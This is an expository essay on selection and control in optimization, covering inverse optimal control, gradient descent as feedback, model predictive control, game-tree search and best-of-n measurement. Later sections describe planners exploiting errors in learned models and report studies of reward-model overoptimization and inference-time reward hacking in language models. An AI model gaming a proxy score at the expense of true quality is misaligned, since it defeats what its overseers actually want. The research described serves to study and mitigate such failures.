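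Kalman's restricted claim is useful because it excludes some controllers. Palan and colleagues wanted to learn a controller from a few noisy expert demonstrations. Fitting a linear rule directly to the demonstrations sometimes produced an unstable controller with infinite cost. When they also required the rule to be optimal for some quadratic cost, the learned controller always had a finite cost in a simulated system with four state variables and two controls. Requiring the rule to be optimal for any objective at all would have changed nothing.

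Obermayer and Muckler were less successful when they applied Kalman's theory to published models of people steering machines. They hoped to calculate what the operators were optimizing, but found the data inconclusive, and some of the models did not fit the theory.

Even if a controller passes the test, we cannot infer a unique objective from it. Palan and colleagues point out that quadratic cost functions that are not just multiples of one another can lead to the same linear rule. Zanon and Bemporad use this freedom. They start from a controller that engineers have already tuned and compute a cost function for a planner, so that the planner copies the controller except when it has to respect a limit. Planners with different cost functions can copy the controller equally well but act differently once a limit applies. So describing a hand-tuned controller as implicitly searching may correctly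 predict its robustness, but it is wrong about how the controller was made, and it does not settle what a real search with "the same" objective would do in new conditions.

### Search algorithms as feedback loops

The opposite reduction starts with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a guess a little way downhill:

new guess = old guess − α × slope at the old guess

where α is the step size. To find where x² − 6x + 10 is lowest, start at 0 with α = 0.25. The slope is 2x − 6, so the guesses are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the distance from the answer, 3, halves each time. This is the shower with a gain of 0.5. If α is above 1, each overshoot is larger than the last.

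Gradient descent is also integral control. The guess is the starting value minus the step size α times the sum of all the slopes so far, just as the heater's output depends on a running total of its errors. The measured quantity is the slope, and its reference value is zero. If the guess settles, the slope must be zero, because any other slope would keep changing the guess, just as any remaining error would keep changing the heater's output.

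Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, turned this resemblance into a method for proving that an algorithm reaches the minimum. They split each algorithm into a linear part, which stores and adds numbers, and a nonlinear part, which returns the slope. The proof then amounts to showing that the loop formed by the two parts is stable. It can be done without knowing the slope function, as long as the curvature of the objective is known to lie between two limits. Control engineers have long used such limits to prove that a loop with a poorly known component is stable.

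The heavy-ball method is a variant of gradient descent that adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one and so builds up momentum. On quadratic functions whose greatest curvature is 25 times the least, the best-tuned gradient descent is guaranteed to shrink the error by only about 8% per step in the long run, while the best-tuned heavy-ball method is guaranteed to shrink it by a third. On other functions with a single lowest point, Lessard and colleagues' analysis could not guarantee that the heavy-ball method was stable once the ratio of greatest to least curvature exceeded 18. This led them to construct a function of one variable, with a ratio of 25, on which the heavy-ball method never finds the minimum.

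They also used the analysis to design algorithms. They searched over the three numbers that define a simple algorithm with momentum and found versions nearly as fast as a standard accelerated method and less sensitive to noise. *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms* (2019) treats the whole task of designing an optimization algorithm as designing a robust controller.

This argument works for algorithms that follow a slope, but it gives no reason to think that comparing candidates is a form of feedback control. In a landscape with two valleys, gradient descent can settle at the bottom of the shallower one, where the slope is zero and the loop has no error left to correct. To find out that the other valley is deeper, an algorithm has to visit both and compare them. The thief with the silent safe doesn't use feedback to choose the next combination.

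Calling the thief's notebook a "state" and the next trial an "update" is as uninformative as saying that every policy is optimal for something, because any program that runs in steps fits that description. Lessard and colleagues' description is informative because the limits on curvature rule out some behaviour.

### Optimizing a machine while it runs

Gradient descent usually works on a formula or a model. Extremum-seeking control does much the same on a running machine whose formula nobody knows. Like Minsky's hill-climber, the controller varies its own setting slightly to determine which way to move it.

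Suppose a solar panel delivers 100 − (v − 30)² watts at a voltage of v, but the controller has only a power meter. Starting at 25 volts, it measures 64 watts at 24 volts and 84 at 26, so the slope is 10 watts per volt. If it changes the voltage by a tenth of the slope at each step, it moves to 26 volts, where the slope is 8, then to 26.8, and so on toward 30. If shade on part of the panel later lowers the best voltage, the measured slope becomes negative and the controller lowers the voltage.

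An ordinary thermostat needs a reference temperature, but this controller finds the best voltage without anyone specifying it. To do so, it has to keep varying the voltage. Even at 30 volts it alternates between 29 and 31, which loses a watt. If it stopped, it could no longer detect that the best voltage had moved. Like the gambler's plays at the slot machines, its trials both provide information and produce its actual results. It can also get stuck on a small peak, as gradient descent can in a shallow valley.

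### Choosing what to evaluate next

Demski makes a different case for control within search. A search algorithm that can't try everything has to choose which candidate to evaluate next. *Selection vs Control* treats this choice as a control problem because the program can't get back the computing time it spends on each evaluation, and it has to reach a good candidate quickly on its only run. Some algorithms model how scores vary across the option space and use the model to choose their next candidates. If each evaluation takes enough resources, it may even be worth searching for the best candidate to test, in which case the controller within the search runs a search of its own.

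Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, built a system of this kind. It had to bring a simulated spaceship to its mothership in exactly 11 time steps, past up to five planets, with enough fuel to fire the thrusters only once. A neural network proposed a thrust, and another component, the manager, decided whether to carry it out or have a model of the ship's motion predict the result. After each prediction, the system stored the result and the network proposed another thrust. The researchers trained the manager by reinforcement learning to minimize the ship's final error plus a penalty for each prediction.

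Evaluating proposals before acting greatly reduced the average loss. With five planets, the loss was 0.583 for a version that acted on its first proposal and 0.068 for one that evaluated its proposals in a perfect simulation. With a learned model that predicted the whole trajectory, it was 0.117, and even a crude model that predicted only the final position reduced it to 0.375. With the perfect simulation and the trajectory model, the loss improved little after two or three evaluations when there were one or two planets, and after five to eight when there were four or five.

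The manager learned to make this trade-off. With either of the better models, it used fewer evaluations as the charge rose, and its total cost stayed close to the lowest that Hamrick and colleagues found by trying each fixed number of evaluations. This supports Demski's point that a policy can steer a computation, since the manager reacts to what has happened so far without listing possible schedules of evaluations.

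The process it steers is not quite selection, however, because the system carries out its latest proposed thrust rather than the best one it has evaluated. Within the simulation, the system corrects each proposal using the earlier predictions, but no model has checked the final one.

### What each translation preserves

Rewriting gradient descent as a feedback loop doesn't change the guesses, the number of slopes measured or the stored numbers, because both descriptions refer to the same computation. But the formula u = −0.618x and the search that gives the same actions are different computations. Suppose the search scores the 1,001 adjustments from −10 to 0 in steps of 0.01. The table compares the formula and the search at x = 10, before and after a change in the problem. The percentages compare the total cost with the lowest possible after the change.

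| | Formula | Search over candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Action before any change | −6.18 | −6.18 |
| Work per step | One multiplication | 1,001 evaluations |
| What it stores | 0.618 | The effect of an adjustment, the cost, and the 1.618 |
| Adjustments cost six times as much, and someone enters the new cost | Has nowhere to enter it; −6.18, 28% above the lowest | −2.12, 12% above the lowest |
| Turning the tap has four times the effect, and someone corrects the model | Has no model; −6.18, and errors grow | −2.41, less than 0.1% above the lowest |
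| Turning the tap has four times the effect, and nobody corrects the model | −6.18, and errors grow | −6.18, and errors grow |

The search adapts better because someone can change the cost or the model separately, without changing the rest. It still isn't perfect in the fourth row because its estimate of future costs, 1.618, was calculated for the old problem. Solving the new equation, P² = P + 6, gives P = 3 and the rule u = −x/3. A designer who remembers the derivation can update the formula this way too, but the controller can't do it by itself.

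A rough estimate of future costs often does little harm. In the original problem, a search that used 1 instead of 1.618 would choose −5 at x = 10, and using this search at every step would raise the total cost by only 3%. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains this by showing that looking one step ahead is one step of Newton's method for solving the Riccati equation, and Newton's method converges very fast near a solution.

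If the tap changes and nobody corrects the model, the search fails in the same way as the formula. Both turn an error of 10 degrees into one of −14.7 degrees, then 21.7. An observer who saw only the water temperature could not tell them apart, before or after the failure. To find out which one was running, the observer would have to look inside the controller, measure how much computation each step took, or change the stored objective or model and see whether the actions changed.

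## Search inside a feedback loop: model predictive control and game-tree programs

The shower program that scored 1,001 adjustments also used feedback, because it measured the water again before each new search. Engineers call this method model predictive control, or MPC. An MPC controller uses a model to search for a good sequence of actions, carries out only the first action, measures the result and searches again. Game programs such as AlphaZero choose their moves in much the same way.

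### Plan, act once, plan again

An MPC controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.
3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan.
4. Go back to the first step.

With a horizon of N steps, the search chooses the actions u(0), …, u(N−1) to

minimize ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

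subject to

x(0) = the measured state

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

every u(k) is in U, and every x(k) is in X

Here ℓ is the cost of a single step, such as x² + u² for the shower, and f is the model. The constraint sets U and X contain the actions the machine can carry out and the states it may enter. If the tap can change the temperature by at most 4 degrees per step, the search leaves out larger adjustments, whereas the formula u = −0.618x has no term for such a limit.

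F is the terminal cost, an estimate of all the costs after the horizon. Without it, a controller can fail even though each of its plans is optimal. *Reducing the Prediction Horizon in NMPC* (2011) explains that MPC solves a series of short-horizon problems instead of one with an endless horizon, which is usually too hard to solve, and that the loop may become unstable as a result. In the shower problem, 1.618x² was the exact terminal cost, so looking one step ahead was enough.

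A short horizon can also leave the controller with no acceptable plan. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If its planner looks only one second ahead, an obstacle won't appear in any plan until it is at most 20 metres away. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, uses a terminal constraint to prevent this and a terminal cost to ensure stability. For the car, the constraint could require every plan to end at a standstill. After the first action, the car could then always follow the rest of the old plan and stay where it stopped.

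Suitable terminal costs and constraints are often hard to design. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) does without them by planning extra steps beyond the horizon and giving the cost of those steps a larger weight. The paper proves, under certain conditions, that a large enough weight makes the controller stable from any state that it can steer close to the target within the horizon. The proof assumes the model f is exact.

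Real models are inexact, which is a good reason to plan again after every action. Suppose that turning the tap has only 80% of the effect the model predicts. If the water is 10 degrees too hot, the controller plans adjustments of −6.18, −2.36, −0.90 and so on, totaling −10. Carrying out the whole plan without measuring would cool the water by only 8 degrees, leaving it 2 degrees too hot. If the controller measures and plans again at each step, the error falls from 10 degrees to 5.1, 2.6 and 1.3, and continues toward zero. This works even though the model is no more accurate, because each new plan starts from the actual temperature.

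This works only if the model is roughly right. In the shower, the errors grow once the tap has more than about 3.2 times the predicted effect. Some actions also do damage that planning again can't undo.

### A robot behind a wall

Planning helps most when the way to the target first leads away from it. Imagine a robot that can move one square at a time on a grid, or wait. Its goal is three squares ahead, but directly in front of it is a wall five squares wide, centered on the robot's column. The way round takes three moves sideways, three forward and three sideways back to the original column. If the distance to the goal is the number of moves it would take without the wall, this detour raises the distance from 3 to 6 over the first three moves, then lowers it to 0 over the next six.

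A robot in a dead end faces a lamp at a distance of 3. If its controller only makes moves that reduce the distance, the robot stays put. It also stays put if it plans four moves ahead and scores each plan by the final distance, because four moves along the detour would leave it at a distance of 5. With six moves, the detour and waiting both end at a distance of 3. With seven, the detour ends at a distance of 2, so the robot makes its first move sideways and plans again.

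Scoring only the end of the plan causes another problem. After three moves sideways, the goal is six moves away, so a plan of seven moves has one to spare. Waiting now and waiting at the end get the same score. If the program breaks the tie by waiting now, it will have a spare move again at the next step, and it may wait forever. Adding up the distances after every move prevents this, because waiting early then raises the total. But it also makes the detour score worse, so the robot needs a longer horizon.

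| How the planner scores a plan | Moves it must look ahead to start the detour |
|---|---|
| Distance at the end | 7 |
| Sum of the distances after each move | 11 |
| The same sum, with the last distance counted five times | 8 |
| True number of moves still needed at the end | 1 |

The third row uses the same idea as Perez and colleagues' heavier weight on the last steps. In the last row, the terminal cost is exact. Waiting leaves nine moves and stepping sideways leaves eight, so the robot needs to look only one move ahead. But calculating the exact terminal cost for every square requires solving the whole maze first.

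### How planners search

The robot has five options at each step, so there are 5^7, or 78,125, sequences of seven moves, and a computer can check them all. A robot arm, however, can set each of its motors to any value in a range, so it has infinitely many sequences. Planners for such machines usually try a sample of the sequences.

The simplest method, random shooting, draws sequences at random, predicts the result of each and keeps the best. It is poor at finding rare solutions. Only six of the robot's 78,125 sequences end at a distance of 2, so 300 random draws have about a 2% chance of including one.

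The cross-entropy method searches in several rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of sequences from a probability distribution, keeps the best tenth or so, and adjusts the distribution to resemble them before drawing the next batch. This makes selection cumulative, as it is for the thief who can hear each dial click, but it can also lead the search to favor poor sequences. If no sequence in the first batch gets round the wall, the best ones will be those that end near the starting square, and the next batch will contain more like them.

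Path-integral control, often called MPPI, doesn't discard the worse sequences. It takes a weighted average of all of them, with weights proportional to

exp(−cost/λ)

where λ is a positive number that someone chooses. Suppose three sequences cost 1, 2 and 4. With λ = 1, they get about 71%, 26% and 4% of the weight. With λ = 10, they get 38%, 34% and 28%. As λ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the best sequence, so the method approaches ordinary selection. Averaging can go wrong when there are two good solutions. If one plan steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, their average may run straight into it.

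Other planners follow the slope of the predicted cost, as gradient descent does. This takes fewer predictions, but the program must be able to calculate the model's slopes.

Explicit MPC does the whole search in advance. Suppose the shower controller looks one step ahead with the terminal cost 1.618x², and the tap can change the temperature by at most 4 degrees per step. The best adjustment for every possible temperature then fits into a table with three rows:

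| Error x | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Below −6.47 | +4 |
| From −6.47 to 6.47 | −0.618x |
| Above 6.47 | −4 |

For any linear model with quadratic costs and linear constraints, the answer has this form, with one linear rule for each region of states. The finished controller finds the right region and applies its rule. It takes the same actions as a controller that searches at every step, but it doesn't have to search. The table suits small, fast devices, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Like the formula for the shower, the table can't adapt by itself when the problem changes.

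### Tree search in Go and chess

In a board game, the controller reads the state from the board, uses the rules as its model, and has to allow for an opponent. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search.

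The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The program uses these to build a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses its estimate to update the average value of every move that led there.

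To decide which move to follow, the program balances how good a move looks against how little it has examined that move. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, follows the move with the highest value of approximately

Q + 1.25 × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

where Q is the move's average value so far and P is the network's probability for it. Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has 80 visits, Q = 0.6 and P = 0.5, while move B has 15 visits, Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3. A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.73, so the next simulation follows B, although A has the better average. The program faces the same choice as someone trying out slot machines, but a bad choice wastes only computing time.

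After a fixed number of simulations or a time limit, the program plays a move that it visited often. After the opponent replies, it searches again from the new position. The network's estimate of the outcome stands in for the rest of the game, so it acts as a terminal cost. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played against, used an evaluation that people built by hand from features such as king safety. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of this kind for Go, so programs had to learn the evaluation.

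A better evaluation lets a program search less. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match doesn't measure the quality of their searches alone.

The results for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go, show more directly what search adds. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network played without looking ahead. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one, so a 2,130-point lead is enormous. The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the first AlphaGo,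 which used search and had beaten the European champion.

The search also trains the network. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search results more closely and its estimates match the actual outcomes. The next search then starts from better suggestions. Over time the network can do in one step some of what used to take many simulations, which is a form of amortized computation.

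MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only the rewards, good moves and final outcomes that the search needs. The program checks which moves are legal in the actual position but not further down the tree, where it relies on having learned to give illegal moves a low probability. The search may even continue past the end of the game.

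In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as the exact rules, even when the program searched for ten seconds per move after training with searches of about a tenth of a second. Longer searches helped much less in 57 Atari video games. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per search and then fell a little, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought was probably because the learned model was less accurate there. They also found that MuZero played well with a single simulation, when it chose moves from the network's output alone, and took this as a sign that the network had already learned much of what search adds.

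### Selecting on a map, steering through the territory

Each of these systems has a selection process inside a control process. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls this the best way known to build very powerful controllers. As with his chess program, an action that succeeds in the model may still fail in the world.

Suppose the robot's map doesn't show the wall. The planner finds a route of three moves with a predicted final distance of 0. No plan could score better, so the planner is perfect as a selector. But the robot runs into the wall and stays at a distance of 3. If its sensors don't add the wall to the map, the planner will make the same plan at every step. Feedback about the robot's position doesn't help, because the error is in the model, which that feedback doesn't correct.

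The search can also happen while the controller is being designed. In Demski's example, a neural network is trained in a physics simulation to control a robot. The simulation is then the map, and its errors can affect the finished controller even if that controller never searches. An MPC controller consults its map before every action, so its prediction can be compared with the result each time. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measures how much too optimistic a plan's prediction was by subtracting the predicted final cost from the actual one. For the robot behind the missing wall, using plain distance as the cost, the difference is 3 − 0 = 3.

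### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A plan can have a good predicted score either because it is good or because the model scores it too favorably, and the search can't distinguish the two cases. Searching for the best predicted score therefore tends to select plans that the model scores too favorably, so a planner can suffer from more than the model's average error.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, saw this in simulated robots. They trained neural networks to predict the movements of five simulated systems and planned with these predictions using the cross-entropy method. One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The model predicted collisions between ball and cup correctly for ordinary movements, but the planner found movements for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom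 of the cup. For a humanoid body, the planner found a sequence of actions that the model predicted would make the body float in mid-air.

In the other four tasks, planning with learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the true simulator, so model errors need not ruin a planner. However, a model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well it worked for planning. Averaging the predictions of several networks doubled the reward in the ball task but didn't fully prevent exploitation. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, had proposed a different remedy. They trained a second network on the same movements as the model and used it to penalize plans unlike those movements, which improved planning.

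More recent work uses models that predict features of camera images. Agrawal and colleagues found that when a planner followed the slope of the predicted cost on a maze task, its predicted result kept improving but its real result hardly did. The cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap. They then trained the model further on states and actions altered slightly in the direction that made its predictions worst. After this training, the slope-following planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

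The cross-entropy method is not always so robust. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) applied it to 148 problems in which a simulated agent had to get through a door in a wall. The planner tried 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. After each round, the researchers tested the current plan by carrying it out from the starting position. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and, in a longer run, to 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that at least one earlier plan had solved.

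The researchers traced much of this to an error in the training data. The agent in the images moved twice as far as the recorded positions indicated, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it, and the planner chose actions that were too large. With further training on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds was 82%.

Tian and colleagues also devised a remedy that doesn't change the model. They trained a small network to infer the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the planner adds a penalty to the cost. This check raised the success rate on the wall problems from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to the planning time in the cases they measured.

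They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8% or less. It was zero for the cross-entropy method on the maze task, with the same type of model that Agrawal and colleagues used. The two papers therefore agree on that task, but the wall problems show that the earlier result doesn't hold everywhere.

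Replanning every few actions reduces the damage. On the wall problems, the cross-entropy method succeeded 88% of the time when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan, and the check raised this only to 89%. Replanning was less effective on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and there the check raised success from 70% to 81%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports only small differences between predicted and actual results on one simulated balancing task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step explain this.

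All these robotics results come from simulations, except for a test by Agrawal and colleagues on recordings of human movement. The check can also lower success where a planner doesn't need it, as it did on one object-pushing task, from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first carrying out a planner's successive plans on about 50 problems to see how many solutions it loses. This requires a simulator or a real machine that can safely run bad plans.

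## Measuring the strength of best-of-n selection and of feedback

Random shooting, the planner that draws action sequences at random and keeps the best, is a special case of best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n candidates independently from a source, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The source can be anything with varied outputs, such as a language model that gives a different answer each time. Best-of-n is the easiest selection process to measure, because a single draw serves as the baseline.

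### What n draws buy

If someone picks the best of n draws and then takes one more, each of the n + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats the old winner with probability 1/(n + 1). On average, that share of the source's outputs would score higher than the winner. For 1,000 draws the share is about a thousandth, or 10 bits in Yudkowsky's measure. In general, n draws give about log₂ n bits, so each further bit takes twice as many draws.

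Best-of-n selection improves the score more when scores vary more widely. If a single draw scores below x with probability F(x), the best of n independent draws does so with probability F(x)^n. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with 10 draws, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before. If men's heights are normally distributed with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of 10 men will average about 186 centimetres, the tallest of 100 about 193, and the tallest of 1,000 about 198.

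### How far selection moves from the source

The winner is also less typical of the source than an ordinary draw. Researchers usually measure this shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = average of ln(q(y) ÷ p(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the source produces the output y, q(y) is the probability that the new process does, and the average is over the new process's outputs. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a process produces only the better half of the source's outputs, each of them becomes twice as probable, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Researchers try to keep the divergence small when they adjust a language model, because a model close to the original has probably kept its other abilities.

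For best-of-n, let u be the share of the source that scores below a given candidate. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n has the probability density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is therefore the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper limit, though many papers had given it as the exact value. For example, if a source outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 scores higher, selection can at most output 1 every time, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats for 1,000 draws and keeps growing with more draws. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include the same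 one twice.

Best-of-n raises the average score nearly as much as any method could for a given divergence from the source. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that when scores are normally distributed, a process with a divergence of K nats from its source can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

| Draws | Bits (log₂ n) | Average best, in standard deviations | KL divergence, at most | Highest possible gain for that divergence |
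|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 1.40 nats | 1.67 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 3.62 nats | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 5.91 nats | 3.44 |

### One task done by selection and by control

As with the missile, someone has to choose the baseline for a controller. For example, a point might start at the origin of a ten-dimensional space and receive 100 random kicks in each dimension, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A run succeeds if the point ends within 3 of the origin in every dimension. An obvious baseline is to let the kicks move the point with no controller acting on it.

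After 100 kicks, the position in each dimension has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, and ends within 3 of the origin 23.6% of the time. The probability that all ten dimensions do so in the same run is 0.236^10, or about 1 in 1.9 million. Selection that repeats the whole run until one succeeds therefore needs about 1.9 million runs on average, and the result counts for 21 bits.

A controller can instead measure the point's offset after each kick and cancel it before the next. Only the last kick goes uncorrected, because the run ends there. A single kick is smaller than 3 with probability 99.73%, so all ten dimensions succeed in 97% of runs. The selection process would need about 6.8 million runs for a 97% chance of at least one success. With twenty dimensions, it would need 3.5 trillion runs to average one success, while the controller would still succeed in 95% of runs.

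The controller does much better than selection because it can correct each dimension separately. If selection could combine a good first coordinate from one run with a good second coordinate from another, it would need only about four runs per dimension.

As with the safe, success is measured as 21 bits whichever method produced it. The bits correspond to the number of tries only if the process draws at random. Demski made a similar point in reply to David Manheim, an AI researcher who had written about Demski's essay. Demski thought Yudkowsky's definition still basically made sense as a measure, but that the underlying idea of optimization as random search did not.

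The 21 bits also depend on the baseline. If the alternative to the controller is to shield the point from all kicks, the point never moves and every run succeeds. Against that baseline, the controller slightly lowers the success rate.

### When the only measurement comes at the end

Suppose that nobody can measure the point's position until the run is over. The controller can still push, but it has no measurements to determine the direction. Because the kicks are equally likely to go either way, any push fixed in advance lowers the chance of success, so the controller does best by not pushing. Selection works as before because it uses only the final position. It still needs 1.9 million runs, provided that someone can repeat the run and discard the failures.

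Even one measurement along the way helps a great deal. If the controller measures and corrects the point's position once, after 90 kicks, the remaining ten kicks leave a standard deviation of 3.2 in each dimension. The controller then succeeds in 1.5% of runs, so selection would take about 67 of these partly controlled runs, on average, to get one success.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* gives a general limit on what measurement can add. It compares closed-loop control, which uses measurements, with open-loop control, which acts without them. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the result for a single round of measurement and action as

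ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

ΔH is the reduction in entropy, the measure of spread that Conant and Ashby used. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that each bit of this information increases the entropy reduction by at most one bit. Without a measurement, I(X; C) is zero, so feedback doesn't increase the reduction.

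This limit applies to how narrowly the outcomes are spread, not to how good they are. Suppose a machine can print any million-bit message if given the right 50-bit password, but prints only zeros if the password is wrong. Someone who learns the password can make it print the message they want, which is a million bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure if every possible message counts equally. The inequality still holds because the printout was already predictable without the password, since it would almost certainly have been all zeros.

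### When the score is only a proxy

So far the score has measured what people want, but in practice it is often a proxy for that. A reward model, for example, is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning about relying on such scores: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

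Ordinary noise makes selection less effective but doesn't reverse its effect. Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 draws, the highest-scoring candidate's quality and error are each 1.09 standard deviations above the mean on average. With 1,000 draws, both averages rise to 2.29. The proxy score therefore overstates the winner's advantage in quality by a factor of two on average, but more draws still give a better result.

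Rare large errors are more harmful. Suppose the score is accurate except for one candidate in 1,000, which gets an enormous score although its true quality is −5. The chance of drawing at least one such candidate is 1% with 10 draws, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The winner's average quality is then about 1.5 with 10 draws, 1.8 with 100 and −2.0 with 1,000. The score is equally accurate in all three cases, but with more draws, one of its large errors is more likely to determine the winner.

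### The 2022 experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

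They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own weights to raise the score. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain followed two different curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

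Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-n always draws from the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a model also increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

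Proxy models that were larger or trained on more data remained more reliable under optimization. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not detect errors that the gold and proxy models shared.

The difference between the two curves may matter less than it seems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted those results about equally well.

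### Over-optimization at inference time

More recent work has concentrated on inference time, when a trained model produces answers with its weights fixed. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows how badly best-of-n can do with a reward model that is accurate on average. It constructs an example in which the source gives a particular bad answer with probability 3/n. The answer is so rare that even a large error in its score hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy, but n draws include it at least 95% of the time. In this example, the shortfall from the best possible result grows with the square root of n.

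In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, as n grows, the average true quality under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. If there is a single peak, one can find the best n by looking for the place where improvement stops. The result holds if true quality itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises, as it does in the usual examples, but they state it for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose that candidates at the proxy percentile u have a true quality of 28u − 50u² + 26u³. The average quality under best-of-n is then 3.8 for one draw, 4.1 for two, 3.8 for eleven and 3.9 for a hundred, so it turns twice.

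Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer form of selection, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ gives the highest score less influence. In one experiment they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Choosing λ well requires some measurements of true quality, which may be hard to get. In some of their other tests, the proxy was so poor that the best choice was not to select at all.

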